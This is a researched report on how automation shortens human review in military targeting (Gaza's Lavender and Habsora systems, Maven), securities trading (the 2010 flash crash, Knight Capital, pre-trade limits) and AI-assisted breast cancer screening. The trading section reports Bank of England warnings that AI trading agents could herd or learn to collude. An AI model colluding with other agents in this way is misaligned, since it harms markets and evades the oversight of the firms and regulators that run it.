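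A separate examination of civilian harm followed, but two officers said the army had set the limit on civilian deaths in advance. In the first weeks it allowed 15 or 20 for each junior member, up from none previously, and more than 100 for some senior commanders.

### Weighing the two accounts

The IDF denies most of this. In a 2024 reply to the Guardian, it called Lavender simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that it does not use AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and that its legal policy had not changed during the war. In its longer account, the IDF says that an analyst must independently examine every suggestion from Habsora, that no tool can be the sole basis for a target, and that commanders may not approve strikes by category without assessing each one.

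These statements mostly describe what the procedures require. They give no figures on how long analysts spent on each target or how often they rejected one, so they can't refute testimony that officers skipped the procedure. The denial about prediction is also hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of an army data science centre, introduced as "Colonel Yoav". He described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranks them, with staff choosing the threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions, and he may have been describing a different system.

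The testimony has weaknesses too. Six people can't represent a whole army, and the 20-second figure comes from one of them. They also disagree about dates. One officer said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved the general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and began tracking everyone on them some weeks later.

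On the other hand, the officers were describing their own actions, and some of them defended the system, so they had little obvious reason to invent the short checks. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) reports that two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, argue that Habsora and Lavender belong only to "a very preliminary" part of the process. Even if they are right about the procedure, people could still be left unprotected if officers spent only 20 seconds on the later stages.

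### Speed or looser rules?

In the contract firm, the lawyers hurried because more drafts arrived. Another explanation fits Gaza at least as well: commanders decided to accept more mistakes and civilian deaths, then used software to carry out that decision. David Omand, a former head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ, leaned towards this view in The National's *Israel’s AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024). He said that people set the rules of engagement, so if things were going wrong, the fault lay in the rules and not in malfunctioning machines.

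Much of the testimony supports Omand. The officers said that after 7 October the army first decided it could bomb any member of Hamas's armed wing at home, which it had previously allowed only for senior commanders. Confirming a target's rank, address and movements by hand took a long time. The army could do this for a few dozen people but not for tens of thousands, so it turned to automation.

The rules also affected how difficult attacks were, even while the software stayed the same. B. said that after the first week, the limit on civilian deaths per junior member dropped from 15 to five. This made attacks very difficult, because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home. The limit later went up again.

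Commanders had already decided on the new rule, but the army could not have applied it to so many people without the software. Pressure on human review began before the war. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. A former member of the targets unit told +972 Magazine that staff had no time to study a target in depth and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. B. also said that officers stopped checking Lavender's choices once it seemed to be right most of the time, which resembles automation complacency.

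Most plausibly, the rules changed first, the software let the army apply them on a huge scale, and the army then shortened the check to keep up. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, attributes the high death toll to a greater tolerance for civilian casualties combined with faster and possibly inaccurate systems. By the officers' account, someone tested a sample and authorised the shorter check, so the change was not quite the unnoticed drift that Rasmussen described.

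The two causes are hard to separate because they have the same effect. Producing more targets lengthens the queue, while tolerating more civilian deaths lowers the cost of an error, and in Bartolucci and Vivo's model either change leads a reviewer to check less. In Gaza both happened within weeks. Several kinds of record could help to tell them apart:

- Dated orders would show whether commanders loosened the rules before or after the backlog of targets grew.
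- Logs of review time would show how the check shrank. If volume was the cause, the time per target should have fallen as more targets waited, even while the rules stayed the same. If the rules were the cause, it should have dropped on the date of an order, whatever the backlog.
- Records from 2021 would be especially useful, because the system was already producing 100 targets a day under stricter limits. If analysts were already rushing then, volume alone had an effect.
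- A comparison between targets that analysts found by hand and those that software suggested, under the same rules, would show whether officers checked the machine's targets less.

The IDF's published accounts contain none of this.

### Maven and the American army

The Pentagon set up the team behind Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project, puts satellite and other sensor data on one map, uses image recognition to pick out possible targets, and passes strike requests up the chain of command. To study how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) interviewed people involved and observed an exercise in June 2023.

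Probasco reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US history. Army leaders hope firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target.

If 2,000 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get two hours of staff time, compared with 72 seconds if 20 people made them. The army may intend to spread those decisions over many units, which would allow more time for each, but the calculation shows how far cutting staff could reduce the attention available for each target.

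The risk to human review depends on whether the software cuts waiting time or staff. Without Maven, staff gather images, ask for permission and match weapons to targets by hand. Cutting the waiting between these steps leaves a commander as much time to think as before. Removing people is riskier, because some of the 2,000 people may have been catching mistakes. Probasco's study does not separate the two savings or give error rates. Its evidence also comes largely from exercises, which end with live fire at practice targets, so a wrong choice does not kill a civilian. Soldiers noticed that one algorithm got worse as the weather changed, and developers then improved it. Such faults could be harder to spot with a minute for each decision.

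The Pentagon has since made Maven a programme of record, which gives it an established place in military planning and budgets, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). In the 2026 war with Iran, Israeli and American forces shared data and coordinated their attacks through linked software. Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* reports that they struck more than 15,000 targets in 15 days, over twice the daily rate in Gaza in 2023, but does not separate Israeli strikes from American ones. It also reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude to identify targets on a large scale.

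The IDF replied to ethical concerns in that report by saying that a person always makes the final decision. That requires only that a person approve each target, so B.'s 20-second approvals would meet it. A high rate of strikes does not prove that approvals were hasty, because staff could have studied a target for weeks before a pilot attacked it in minutes. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the unit that builds much of the IDF's software, said that preparation had allowed forces to carry out preplanned strikes quickly. Investigators would need to know the time spent on each target, as well as the number of strikes, to tell whether staff had studied the targets that thoroughly.

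### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on this subject is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). According to the department's summary, the directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate the weapons must use "appropriate care" and obey the law of war.

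The directive does not set a minimum time for approving a target or say how thoroughly a person must examine it. There is a reasonable case for flexibility, since a crew defending a ship from a missile may have only seconds, while staff planning a strike on a building may have days. But the Pentagon could set different minimums for different kinds of strike. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 version for keeping ambiguous wording from the 2012 version.

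The directive also fits poorly with software such as Maven, which recommends targets that people then attack with ordinary weapons. Its rules on weapon design have little to do with how carefully an officer reads a recommendation. Senator Ruben Gallego raised a related gap in a June 2026 letter asking the Pentagon which staff responsible for preventing civilian harm were working on AI decision-support systems as well as on autonomous weapons (Gallego, 2026).

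The rule may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

Congress may define the phrase itself. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a register of failures and near misses. None of these provisions sets a minimum review time, but investigators could use the records to look for hurried approvals. The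 bill would also make the Pentagon's testing office responsible for ensuring that the systems work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, so it could have more work to do with fewer staff.

### Using software to protect civilians

Software could also improve the check. The IDF argues that its tools bring relevant intelligence together, which makes analysts better informed and less likely to make mistakes. It also told the Washington Post that the tools had reduced harm to civilians. The IDF already uses planning software to make sure that air strikes do not hit places where its own troops are. In principle, similar software could warn a commander about a school or a newly crowded shelter. B. argued that a statistical system was more trustworthy than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

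These benefits depend on the data and on how commanders use the result. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on approximations and faulty data. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said software had miscounted the civilians in homes. Even a perfect count would not protect a family of ten if the limit were 20. RUSI accepts that AI could refine targeting, but concludes that in Gaza the IDF used it more for speed than for accuracy.

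Before the 2023 war, the Israeli army's checks before striking a tower block included emptying the building, which took two to three hours, according to people who had worked on such strikes. Staff phoned the residents, fired warning missiles and watched drone footage to confirm that people were leaving. In 2023, +972 Magazine found at least two residential towers that the army had bombed without warning. Software that finds targets faster could give staff more time for such evacuations, but only if commanders are willing to wait.

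## Financial trading: from human approval to automatic limits

Armies still require a person to approve each target, but for years most orders in large stock and futures markets have gone out without anyone reviewing them first. Computers decide when to send these orders, at what price and to which exchange, while people choose the strategy, write the program and set its limits. Most of this automation came before today's AI and used programs that followed fixed rules, so trading is mainly a historical example of an industry that automated a human checkpoint almost completely.

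### The race for speed

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied two investments whose prices should always move together, because both follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. One is the E-mini, a futures contract traded on an exchange in Chicago, and the other is SPY, a fund whose shares trade on exchanges around New York. If the E-mini rises first, a trader can sell it and buy SPY before SPY's price catches up, for a profit at almost no risk.

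The median gap of this kind lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. According to the Richmond Fed, the profit from each gap stayed about the same, so being faster helped a firm take profit from its rivals but didn't create more profit.

Suppose two firms share $10 million a year from these gaps. One spends $3 million a year on a faster connection and takes the full $10 million, which raises its profit from $5 million to $7 million. The other now earns nothing, so it buys the same connection and wins back its half. Each firm ends up with a profit of $2 million instead of $5 million. Neither can stop paying for its connection alone, because it would save $3 million but lose $5 million in revenue. AI developers face similar pressure when they consider slowing down alone.

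Trading firms paid for very small advantages in speed. In 2010, Spread Networks opened a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round-trip time from roughly 16 milliseconds to 13.

A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, so people were already too slow to compete by 2005. A five-second approval would have lasted about 700 times as long as the median gap in 2011.

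Even a firm that did not want to compete on speed could not approve its orders by hand. Many firms make money by continuously posting prices at which they will buy and sell. When news arrives, they have to change those prices before a faster trader accepts the old ones. A firm that waited for a person to approve each change would lose money most times news arrived.

Slower investors, such as pension funds, have more choice. A person there can still decide to sell a million shares. Selling them all at once would push the price down, so software splits the sale into many small orders. The person approves the sale and chooses the software but doesn't see the small orders.

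### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on its shares. The company left the sale to a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly that used up the order, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), MarketWatch's edited summary of the report by two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

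The same company had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that also took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. Markets were under unusual stress on 6 May, so the comparison doesn't prove that a slower sale would have prevented the crash.

The program sold more when trading was heavy, on the assumption that a busy market could absorb more. Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. They soon began selling the contracts to each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, every 1,000 contracts they traded with each other led the program to try to sell about 90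 more, although no long-term buyer had appeared. The E-mini fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, even though the fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares then had their own crisis. Many trading firms' systems stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real or a data fault, how much their firms had already lost, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they could follow only some of their usual shares. Others left the market completely. With so few buyers, some shares sold for a penny.

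*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) is an SEC adviser's inside account of the investigation. At one point, shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23%, and hardly anyone bought them. A minute later they were down 36%, and in the next five minutes they rose by more than 25%. Berman argues that buyers held back because they did not trust what they were seeing. Each firm had a good reason to pause, but they paused at different times and in different ways, which left the others trading in a market with few buyers.

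People reviewed these trades only after they had been made. Once the market had closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. The regulators took almost five months to publish their full explanation. Assembling the share-trading data took three of those months.

The causes are still disputed. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders in the E-mini did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Berman likewise concluded that high-frequency traders had neither started the selling nor steadied the market. In 2016 a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-mini market with orders he meant to cancel, and American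 authorities said his orders had contributed to the crash.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. It wrote new code for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The programme was due to start on 1 August 2012, only four weeks after the SEC had approved it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong, in findings that Knight neither admitted nor denied.

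The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and stopped once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop when it should. The new code also reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on.

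Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code to Knight's servers in stages but missed one of the eight. Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could no longer count what it had already traded.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. If a person had needed five seconds to approve each trade, Knight would have needed about 7,400 people to keep up.

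Human checks could have prevented this at a much earlier stage, when there was plenty of time:

| When | What Knight missed |
|---|---|
| 2005 | A test of Power Peg after moving its share counter |
| October 2011 | A wider review after test data left in another system caused a loss of nearly $7.5 million |
| Late July 2012 | A second person to check all eight servers |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | 97 automatic emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled", all sent before the market opened at 9:30 |
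| After 9:30 a.m. | An automatic comparison of orders entering the system with orders leaving it |
| After 9:30 a.m. | An automatic stop when the firm's positions grew too large |

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing stopped trading when the account passed it. If all the unwanted trades went through that account, it would have passed the limit in less than a second at that morning's average rate.

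Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, gave no automatic warning and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well.

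Knight's written approvals were also weak. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order system failed. In March 2012 the chief executive was supposed to certify that the controls complied with the SEC's rule. Because of a drafting error, the signed certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and the chief executive did not notice. This approval was clearly nominal, but a growing queue did not cause it. The SEC also doesn't attribute the missed server to the four-week deadline.

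### What replaced the person

The rule that Knight broke, Rule 15c3-5, dates from November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look like mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. People therefore still make decisions under the rule, but they do so when setting the limits rather than by approving each order.

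The rule was already in force when Knight failed, so it was clearly not enough to prevent the failure. Knight's $12 million penalty was the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). No loss on Knight's scale from runaway orders has become public in the American share market since. This is encouraging, although brokers may also have learned from Knight's near-collapse.

An accident at Citigroup in London in May 2022 shows more clearly what automatic limits do. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered a basket worth $444 billion. According to the British regulators who later fined the bank, its systems blocked most of this, $255 billion, outright. The rest went to a selling program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. The bank's systems had also shown the trader 711 warnings, but these stopped none of the order. Only the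 first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could dismiss all the warnings without scrolling down.

Exchanges have added controls of their own, and economists have proposed others. Most leave no time for a person to think.

| Control | How it works | Time for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The broker's software rejects an order that is too big or looks wrong | None |
| E-mini pause in 2010 | The exchange stops trading for 5 seconds | Enough to notice |
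| Single-share halt from 2010 | A move of 10% within five minutes stops trading in that share | 5 minutes |
| Deliberate delay at the exchange IEX | Incoming orders wait 350 millionths of a second | None |
| Proposed batch auction | The exchange collects orders and matches them together, for example ten times a second | None |

Trading halts loosen the tight coupling between markets by letting work wait. The five-second pause on 6 May is the best-known success, though we can't tell from one case whether the price would have recovered anyway. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

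The SEC's chair told Congress in May 2010 that halting trading in a single share would give the market time to attract buyers and find a reasonable price. By October the halts had affected about a dozen shares, and Berman judged the trial a success. On 24 August 2015, a later version, which also keeps prices within a moving band, halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Traders struggled to value funds when they could not trade the shares inside them, so halts can spread problems if many happen at once. The simpler halts that stop the whole market for 15 minutes took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time.

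IEX's delay gives the exchange time to update certain prices before a fast trader can exploit the old ones. Batch auctions would go further and remove most of the reward for speed. If an exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, a firm that is one millisecond faster than its rivals gains only when news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, which happens about one time in a hundred. Otherwise all the firms get their orders in, and the best price wins. Chicago Booth notes that most exchanges already open the day with an auction of this kind. Trading in the E-mini also restarted with one after its five-second pause.

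In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that batching would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more buyers and sellers would be waiting at each price. Experience hasn't yet shown whether this is true. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every few seconds for years, then moved to continuous trading in 2020. Even with batch auctions, computers would still control individual orders, since nobody can approve one in a tenth of a second.

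### One day to settle

After computers match a buyer and a seller at a price, the trade still has to be settled, which means exchanging the shares for money. Before settlement, the fund manager, its broker and the bank that holds its assets have to agree on what the fund bought, for which accounts and at what price. Back-office staff used to fix many of the mismatches by telephone and email.

On 28 May 2024 the United States cut the time between trade and settlement from two working days to one. The clearing house that handles most American share trades, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), moved its main deadline for confirming trades from 11:30 the next morning to 9 p.m. on the day of the trade. This cut the time to confirm a trade made at the 4 p.m. close from 19 and a half hours to five.

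Suppose a fund manager has 60 mismatched trades at the close and each takes 20 minutes to fix, which is 20 hours of work. Under the old deadline, two people could each work five hours that evening and five the next morning. Under the new deadline, which falls at 2 a.m. in London, the firm needs four people that evening to fix the same trades, or software that prevents half of the mismatches.

Many firms automated the matching or moved staff to North America. The SEC required the companies that match trades to work towards processing them without manual steps and to report their progress every year.

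The results look good so far. DTCC reported that the share of trades confirmed by 9 p.m. rose from 73% in January 2024 to about 95% after the change, while the share that failed to settle on time stayed at around 2%. These figures can't show whether staff now miss more mistakes of other kinds, because a trade in which a fund buys the wrong share can still settle on time if everyone confirms it.

A regulator set this pace, rather than competition between firms. Firms had 15 months' notice, everyone faced the same deadline, and a firm that confirmed its trades by 5 p.m. took no business from one that finished at 8. Unlike high-frequency traders, they had no reason to keep getting faster. The industry's main trade bodies had themselves campaigned for faster settlement. A shorter wait leaves less time for a buyer or seller to go bankrupt before the trade settles, so brokers have to set aside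 less money as protection. But a common deadline, if it is short enough, still reduces the time available for human checks, even when firms aren't competing on speed.

### What the Bank of England expects from AI

The Bank of England set out its main concerns about AI in finance in April 2025 and chose AI in financial markets as one of four areas to watch. Its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms were using advanced AI, such as agents, in their core trading and investment. Firms thought these systems were too hard to predict and explain for the gains to be worth the risk.

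The committee expected this to change, possibly quickly. It also warned that a firm deciding whether to use AI agents may not consider the cost to others if markets become more prone to sudden moves. Budish and colleagues found a similar problem in the speed race, where each firm had good reason to spend money but the firms as a group gained nothing from it.

The Bank's main worry is that many agents could react in the same way at once. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told Parliament that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when trading agents herd, and might explore whether firms could give them goals that take account of the public interest. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported that in November Jonathan Hall, another member of the Bank's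 committee, warned that agents could also learn to collude. These are forecasts, and the Bank has not reported a market crash caused by AI agents.

Pre-trade limits should work as well on an AI agent's orders as on any other program's, because they check the order and not the reasoning behind it. They are less useful than market-wide halts against herding, since a thousand firms can all sell at once while each stays within its limits. The Bank is also exploring "kill switches" for AI trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). If a person has to press the switch, firms will need to decide beforehand when they should press it. Knight's staff could have disconnected their system at any time during those 45 minutes, but they had no instructions on when to do so.

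## Breast cancer screening: speeding up the check itself

Financial firms took people out of individual trades because people were too slow. Hospitals that screen for breast cancer have instead used AI to speed up the human check, while the steps before it go no faster. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned women to a check with or without AI, then waited two years to see which cancers the people reading the scans had missed. Their results are the strongest evidence against the idea that AI speedups weaken human review.

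### Who gets a second reader

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists (doctors who specialise in reading scans) examine each one. A second reader finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,300 extra readings. This is a lot of work for each additional cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

The Swedish trial, MASAI, tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that most needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 by how likely it was to show cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

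Radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists turned on the marks only after reading the images without them. The software flagged the riskiest 1%, and radiologists had instructions to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software could not clear or recall anyone itself.

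The interim results, which cover the first 40,000 women in the AI group, show how unevenly the cancers fell:

| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |

In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a busy reviewer also spends the most time on the riskiest items. But that reviewer ignores low-risk items completely, whereas in Sweden a radiologist read every mammogram.

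### Fewer readings, more cancers found

The main result comes from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues), published in The Lancet in January 2026. The counts of readings and recalls come from an earlier paper, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
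| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Women called back | 1,027 | 1,110 |
| False alarms | 765 | 772 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 93 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening caught. False alarms did not rise, and in both groups about 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear.

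Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a harder test because they include the ones that readers missed. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the data fit anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't prove that AI lowers the number. Its main aim was to show that AI doesn't raise the number by more than 20%, and it was large enough to do that.

The number of readings fell by 44%, the same as in the interim results. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved, but they estimate that one radiologist reading 50 mammograms an hour would have needed 4.6 months to do the readings avoided up to the interim stage. A reading with AI may take longer, since some involve looking twice, but the average reading time would have to rise by almost 80% to cancel the saving.

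The higher sensitivity needs more careful interpretation. Two randomly chosen groups of this size should develop about the same number of cancers, yet doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Double reading would probably have caught many of the other 65 at the next screening, so those women could start treatment earlier. Others may never have caused harm, and finding them leads to treatment the women didn't need.

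Hernström and colleagues found evidence for both. The AI group had no more of the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, which usually grows slowly. The next round of screening should help to settle this, because it should find fewer cancers if AI caught them early.

### Why the check held up

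The Swedish programme invites most women aged 40 to 74 every 18 months to two years, so the number of mammograms depends on the population and the screening schedule, and using AI to read them did not increase it. In a software company, the people who send work to a reviewer also have AI tools, so the amount of work to review can increase.

The researchers could also count the mistakes by matching the women's records to the regional cancer registry, which includes cancers that screening missed. Code review has no equivalent record of missed errors.

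The researchers had set the rule for when a second reader was needed in advance, so a radiologist with a long list could not decide to do without one. They had also agreed that they could halt the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women by the interim stage, instead of the usual 5, but it had found 6.1.

A hospital that buys the software doesn't automatically get these protections. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions had already started using AI when the trial's final results came out. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says there is "a rather low bar to get started", because a hospital only has to connect the software to its existing systems. Checking every patient against a cancer registry and following the results for two years takes much more effort.

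The trial also used only one reading centre and one AI system, and most of its radiologists were experienced. Non-randomised studies elsewhere have had encouraging results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme the reading workload fell by 33.5% with AI, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalls did not increase.

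An update to the software can change who gets a second reader, even if the rule stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1% with the older version. Both versions gave a 10 to about 45% of interval cancers, so under the Swedish rule most of those women would have had only one reader. A second reader could not have caught all of these cancers, because many interval cancers leave no clear sign on the earlier mammogram.

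### When the AI is wrong

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, and gave them suggestions that appeared to come from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, the radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were right only 19.8% of the time, and very experienced readers 45.5%. A wrong category doesn't always lead to a wrong decision about recalling a patient.

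Experience protected readers more from AI errors in a smaller experiment with brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of one set of scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when AI had marked a false finding. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases.

The radiologists in MASAI often overruled the software. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 38.9% of the women it had flagged as the riskiest 1%. This is good evidence that they did not simply accept its false alarms, but much weaker evidence about whether they made the opposite mistake of trusting a low score and barely looking at the mammogram.

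Lång and colleagues intended the scores to make radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk mammograms and less inclined to recall women with low scores. But a radiologist who reads only mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 will find about one cancer every 100 hours. Automation complacency could easily make this reading a formality. The researchers warn that reliance on AI may grow once studies show that it is safe. The trial could not test this, because nearly all its radiologists learned the early results only after the last woman had enrolled.

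Hospitals could test it themselves by slipping old mammograms with known cancers into the low-score list and counting how many the radiologists catch.

### Do doctors lose the skill?

Radiologists who always use AI might also get worse at reading without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% afterwards. A change in patients or workload between the two periods could explain part of the fall.

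A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the estimates are so imprecise that the experienced doctors' true rate could have fallen to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one.

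Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. Training with AI may even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had learned with it did better in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

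In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they switched between working with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors did. Without AI they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, about the same as the programme had found before the trial. This figure could hide a small decline, but a drop of a fifth, as in Poland, would probably have shown.

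### Where the saved time goes

Hernström and colleagues expect radiologists to spend the time saved on more complex work with patients. The trial did not track how radiologists used that time, and health services are considering several other uses for it.

One use of the saved time is to screen more women. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that guidelines now recommend screening at younger and older ages than before, which will add to the workload. In MASAI, 100 women needed about 207 readings without AI and 115 with it. If a programme expanded from ages 50 to 69 to ages 45 to 74, it would screen roughly 50% more women. It would then need about 173 readings for every 207 it needed before AI, so the saving would shrink from 44% to 17%. This may be an excellent use of the time, but it would leave the radiologists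 nearly as busy as before, as Woods's law predicts.

AI can also create new work by finding women who need more tests. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial that offered MRI scans to women whose mammograms were normal but whose AI risk score was high. Those who had the scan were less than a fifth as likely to have a cancer that screening failed to catch early. Someone has to read each scan, which contains far more images than a mammogram.

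Reading mammograms faster doesn't relieve staff shortages at other stages of screening. Ireland's health service is considering AI partly because it lacks radiographers, the staff who take the images, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026). Software that reads the images won't help radiographers take them faster.

### Pressure on the last reader

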